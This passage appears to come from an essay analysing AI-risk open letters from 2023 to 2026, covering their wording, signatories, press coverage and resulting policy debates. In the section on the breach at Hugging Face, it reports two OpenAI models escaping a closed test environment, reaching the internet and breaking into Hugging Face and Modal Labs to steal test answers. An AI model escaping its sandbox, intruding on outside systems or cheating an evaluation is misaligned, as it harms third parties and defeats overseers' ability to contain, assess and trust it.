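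Studies of news coverage do not settle the question either. A Columbia Journalism Review article dates the real growth in online coverage of ChatGPT to January and February 2023, before the pause letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release. That increase is moderate, and the most frequent trigger for one of the categories was the word "problem". In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found many more articles about short-term risks from January 2023 and a smaller rise in articles about long-term ones, including one that accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Both 2024 studies take ChatGPT as the turning point, so neither can separate the effect of the March letter from that of the May statement.

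The twelve members of the European Parliament cited the pause letter, and von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the extinction statement. Sunak's speech, six days before the summit, is the closest documented link between either text and the event. But a politician may quote a text because it changed his mind or because it supports what he had already decided, and the quotation alone is not enough to tell which.

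Telling these apart would require knowing what officials were planning before 29 March and before 30 May. Dated drafts, minutes and emails from Downing Street and the White House could show this. Interviews would help less, because people tend to remember famous documents as turning points. Search data could show that the public noticed each text, but not whether it influenced ministers, who could hear from Sam Altman directly. Pollsters could have shown the statement to a random half of a large sample and then asked everyone about specific laws, which would at least have measured its effect on voters.

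Miotti said in advance what would count as success, which the organisers of the two texts had not done. In his paper, a summit that endorsed voluntary measures and ignored extinction risk would be "insufficient". An "adequate" one would acknowledge that continued development of the most advanced AI posed a risk of extinction, and agree in principle to limit the growth of systems. An "excellent" one would commit governments to concrete limits. The summit's declaration fell short of "adequate", since it warned of catastrophe but contained no agreement to limit anything. By this standard the pause letter failed. The standard is harsher on the extinction statement, whose signatories had asked for no limits.

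### Whether to ask for less than one wants

The summit also sharpened an argument among people who feared extinction. Its agenda included voluntary "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities grow. Leahy and Gabe thought that many people who endorsed these policies privately believed that work on AGI should stop altogether. They said they kept hearing from such people that a stop would be best but was infeasible, that asking for it would damage their credibility, and that it was therefore better to ask for something feasible and be careful about what they said.

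They called this lying, because they thought that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others is lying even if everything you say is true. They also thought it was bad strategy, because each expert who keeps quiet makes those who speak look more isolated. They wrote that Amodei had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They told readers who felt trapped by the Overton window, "YOU ARE the Overton window," and wanted safety organisations and lab employees to say publicly that in a sane world all progress towards AGI would stop, and that if it did not, there was more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die.

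In the most popular reply, a commenter named Daniel argued that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she does not hide that she would prefer $20. An animal advocate added that social movements have always compromised and worked from inside institutions. Another commenter thought both approaches were useful, since a radical group can make moderate requests look reasonable. Someone else asked whether most people at the labs and funders believed the sentence that Leahy and Gabe wanted them to say. If they did not, ordinary disagreement would be called dishonesty under the new norm.

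Daniel's example is persuasive, and so is his condition, because an official who hears an adviser recommend audits needs to know whether the adviser thinks audits are enough. One commenter cited Altman's Senate testimony as an example of what happens when that condition isn't met. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". That was true, but it left out extinction, the subject of a statement he signed two weeks later.

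The extinction statement passes Daniel's test fairly well, because its organisers openly explained why they had left out remedies, and anyone could look up which signatories had also called for a pause. The pause letter made a bolder demand but was less candid. Tegmark told Albergotti that if anyone builds uncontrolled superintelligence, "we all go extinct", but the letter his institute had asked people to sign in March never used the word "extinct".

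## How letters of 2025 and 2026 combined short wording with a demand

The organisers of two later texts tried to make a demand in few words. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down, in case they are needed. The second request was much more modest than the first, and this difference had a large effect on who was willing to sign.

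### A prohibition in 30 words

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The demand is one sentence, only eight words longer than the extinction statement. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists the worries behind the demand, from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". Because these worries are in the preamble and not in the sentence itself, someone who cares about jobs but thinks extinction far-fetched can still sign.

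The drafters avoided several of the pause letter's problems. They named no model, which ruled out a mistake like the one about GPT-5. They replaced the six-month period with two conditions, so reporters would have no date on which to announce that the demand had failed. Superintelligence also did not exist yet, so no company would have had to stop work immediately.

But they did not specify who should impose the prohibition, how broad a consensus would be enough, or when a very capable system becomes a superintelligence. The launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (online copy dated March 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely than the preamble does, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition years before it met the preamble's.

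The second condition goes beyond anything in the 2023 texts because it would let the public refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had asked in 2023 whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for creating a godlike AI. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* objected that no technology had ever met the 2025 statement's conditions, including fire, the printing press and the car. That may be true, but carmakers, unlike some AI developers, did not warn that their product might kill everyone.

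Pollsters tested the pause letter in 2023 after it came out, but this time the institute published its own poll with the statement. In that poll, 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64 per cent figure is much better evidence of support for the statement.

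### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The institute recruited signatories from far outside the technology world. Those on the political right included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. The scientists included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed.

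Bannon and Rice know no more about machine learning than most people, so their names would have added little to a statement about whether AI is dangerous. But half of this demand concerns public consent, and on that subject a preacher or a politician has as much right to speak as a computer scientist. Having both of them on the list also makes it hard to dismiss as partisan. Hinton's signature is notable because his name came first on the May 2023 statement, which contained no demand, and here he called for a prohibition.

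The institute's publicity does not name Elon Musk or the three lab heads whose signatures had made the extinction statement news, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. According to the preamble, many leading AI companies state that they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, so a lab head who signed would have been asking governments to outlaw his own company's goal.

Some lab employees below the top leadership did sign. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with two AI executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. Zhang was chief executive of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI. His signature is better evidence against the claim that nobody in China would accept limits than those of the professors who signed in 2023, though it isn't evidence of the Chinese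 government's position.

### Checking and counting the names

After the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute introduced email confirmation and staff review of signatures. It now also filters out spam and duplicates, and reserves the label "verified" for people whom staff have contacted directly or who have publicly announced that they signed. These checks would have caught most of the pranks of March 2023. The institute also seems to have improved its launch by recruiting signatories before the public could sign. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, presumably people the staff had recruited in advance, in addition to signatures from the public.

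The institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. One undated copy of the statement's page shows 71,390, and a copy of the institute's list of letters from some time after 24 March 2026 shows 134,015, about four times as many as the pause letter collected. Not all of these signatures went through the same checks. The count of 71,390 includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from launch day, plex (2025) guessed that Ekō checked names less strictly. Since anybody can sign, the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

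### Headlines, and an argument about definitions

Prince Harry replaced Musk in the headlines. His name comes first in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and AFP's headline begins with "Celebrities". Both headlines still stated what the signatories wanted to stop. AFP wrote in its first sentence that they had called for "an end" to superintelligence development, and mentioned the conditions only in the second. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* noted that the institute's 2023 letter had not slowed the industry at all. The right-wing youth organisation Turning Point USA reported the news and printed the statement in full.

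Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, was hostile and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, which is inaccurate because the signatories object only to superintelligence. He was endorsing a more careful critic, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball debated Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded after the statement came out.

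Ball argued that a prohibition would require a law defining superintelligence. He thought any plausible definition would also cover systems that people want. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and be better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. He said that in practice officials would pick a future model that sounded too frightening, such as GPT-7, and ban it.

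He also argued that finding out whether superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it and testing them under controlled conditions, rather than speculating. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, and it would gain a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". This is the best objection to the statement, because it suggests that scientists could not reach the required consensus without doing some of the prohibited work.

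Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a system would not cause unacceptable harm, as drug makers have to satisfy the FDA. He cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. His account was badly wrong. The true history would have supported his argument, because an FDA reviewer refused to approve the drug and nearly all the children it harmed were born in other countries.

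Ball correctly said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban. A drug company may develop and test a medicine before the FDA allows it to be sold, whereas the statement's signatories called for a prohibition on development. Russell weakened the demand further in the launch release, where he called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI takes the word "prohibition" literally. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he cites the statement as evidence of growing political momentum behind an international ban. The 30-word statement leaves readers unsure what its signatories want governments to do, while the 22-word statement of 2023 left them unsure what signatories believed.

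Other supporters defended the vagueness. According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out a plan. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners had demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". This is a good reply to anyone who expects a letter to be as precise as a law. But Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to implement, and he had a point, because a child's age is easy to check.

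Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because his objection was to the "until proven safe" part. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed, because he had imagined that the drafters added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Ball's estimate of the danger probably matters more than either man's theory about the wording. When the debate's host asked him for the probability of doom, he said 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Someone who thinks the risk is anywhere near that small will object to a ban over almost any side effect.

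### A longer text for organisations

The institute returned to a longer format in March 2026 with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles meant to define the goals of what Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, called an emerging movement. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of endorsing organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such organisations answer to their members and have different reasons to dislike AI companies. A list of principles can include something for each of them, as the pause letter's list of governance measures did for its signatories.

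### What the labs' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of about 150 words. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country will slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

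They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so an employee could sign and keep training the next model without contradicting himself. In March 2023, by contrast, Fortune found nobody from OpenAI among the pause letter's signatories.

The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the extinction statement while at OpenAI, also signed the letter, though Schulman and Sutskever had since moved to other companies.

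Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that having no plan for doing so "would be negligent". This fits his complaint that the 2025 statement demanded an outcome without a plan.

Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's employees had signed by counting mentions of the company's name on the letter's page and dividing by its LinkedIn headcount. His figures from the evening of the launch appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

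| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These figures are rough, since the headcounts cover whole workforces, including people who may not have been asked to sign. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. But about 96 per cent of the three companies' employees had not signed the letter, so the figures do not support the view of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that it represented "consensus across labs". Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

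### Endorsements from the companies

Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research had shown the need for such tools. In June it had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's endorsement was more guarded. The company said it believed that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it. The pause letter had quoted the words "at some point" from an earlier OpenAI statement and replied, "That point is now." More than three years later, the company still placed the moment in the future, although it offered to help develop the tools.

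Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, but he did not sign it, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. He said the industry might have to slow down in a way that did not "feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like collusion among the labs. In 2023, critics had accused him of seeking regulatory capture. Collusion is a legal problem because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, also mentioned antitrust, which is one good reason to address such a letter to a government.

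The companies' support made the letter more credible, but it also meant employees were putting no pressure on their employers. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that letters from staff work when aimed at management, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return as chief executive. The same reader expected this letter to fail because the United States would not give international bodies control of a key military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters were extremely useful because they give officials cover to act.

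### The breach at Hugging Face

A week before publication, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. Axios reported that they had also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

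Nolan treated the breach as the background to the letter. It probably persuaded some people to sign, but it is less likely to have been the reason for writing the letter. The signatories do not mention the breach, and Anthropic had written about their main worry, automated AI research, in June. The organisers would also have struggled to agree on a text with several rival companies and collect more than 1,100 signatures in seven days. Most likely they had started earlier, and the breach gave reporters and politicians a reason to pay attention. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the letter almost seemed like "a call for help".

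Another letter that month complicated OpenAI's position. On 24 July a group of companies led by Microsoft had published an appeal against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed it later, according to Willison, while Anthropic did not. A person could consistently support both letters, but an agreement to pace AI would be much harder to enforce if anyone could download the most capable models.

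### "Pace" and "slow"

Some reporters missed the difference between asking for tools and asking for a slowdown. Hadas Gold of CNN wrote that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development so that safety measures could catch up. But Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Reporters had similarly described the pause letter as asking for six months, omitting the words "at least".

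The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was against stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. All three could honestly make the same request because it commits nobody to using the tools.

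Nate Soares, who had signed the institute's mild letter in 2015, went through the new one clause by clause and found it too soft. He compared its opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to bridge engineers saying that better commutes are not guaranteed while experts argued over whether the bridge would collapse. He thought "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking while signatories thought of human extinction. He thought the letter should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He still called it progress and thanked the organisers.

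Mowshowitz liked Soares's version better but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He is probably right, since OpenAI's lawyers and press officers may well have read every line. The more practical weakness is that the letter does not specify any intervention, which Mowshowitz says the policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out. An official could meet the request as written by funding a workshop.

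### What the organisers changed after 2023

The Future of Life Institute has openly connected one change, in its verification process, to its experience with the pause letter. In March 2023 it admitted to trouble with verification and said it had improved the process, and its current rules are much stricter. Tegmark also defended the 2025 statement's lack of detail, but he described it as normal for a moral demand rather than as a lesson from the pause letter.

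Other changes have to be inferred from the texts. In the 2025 preamble, the institute says it wants to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" against rushing to build superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had used the same twelve words in 2023, so the drafters almost certainly consulted the extinction statement. The center told its newsletter readers that its own statement had been meant to establish a consensus, and the pause letter to demand a specific policy on a clear schedule. It said the new statement expressed a consensus and also called for action.

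"Pacing the Frontier" came from different people, with support from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). They avoided the word "pause", and Mowshowitz's experience suggests why. He declined to sign the pause letter in 2023 but was glad that it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong, because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, and because it had weakened the extinction statement. He signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 one, so he does not oppose letters in general. But he did not organise the employees' letter, and although he praised the word "pace", its drafters may have chosen it for other reasons.

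Viemccoy called it the first letter of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the labs could not do by themselves. He signed the letter, and his employer had helped with the wording.

### Politicians take up both demands

Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had already suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's, and that it had published few rules for doing so. The government could evidently slow individual companies, but the signatories had asked for a system that other countries would join.

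Legislators took up the idea of a prohibition that autumn. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and make the government seek an international ban. Miotti called it the first of its kind in the world. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with a similar aim, and Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti cites these events alongside the 2025 statement as signs of momentum, but introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and he lobbies for such laws and had been giving congressional offices a draft bill of his own. The Hugging Face breach was also recent, so the statement's contribution is uncertain.

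By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for pacing. This dismayed Miotti, who argued that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Thayer (2026), a conservative columnist, rejected pacing for a different reason. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, he urged AI companies to shift their attention from self-improving systems to curing disease. His headline contradicts the employees' slogan, but he shares their unease about AI that builds better AI. Johnnie Moore had made a similar point in support of the 2025 prohibition, calling for powerful tools to cure diseases but no autonomous machines smarter than people.

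World leaders also spoke of pacing at the United Nations in September. Anthony Aguirre welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said that the urgency required practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Four days later the institute responded to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for pressure on the companies to "immediately" limit their use of AI to improve AI. The institute had used the same word about training runs in March 2023.
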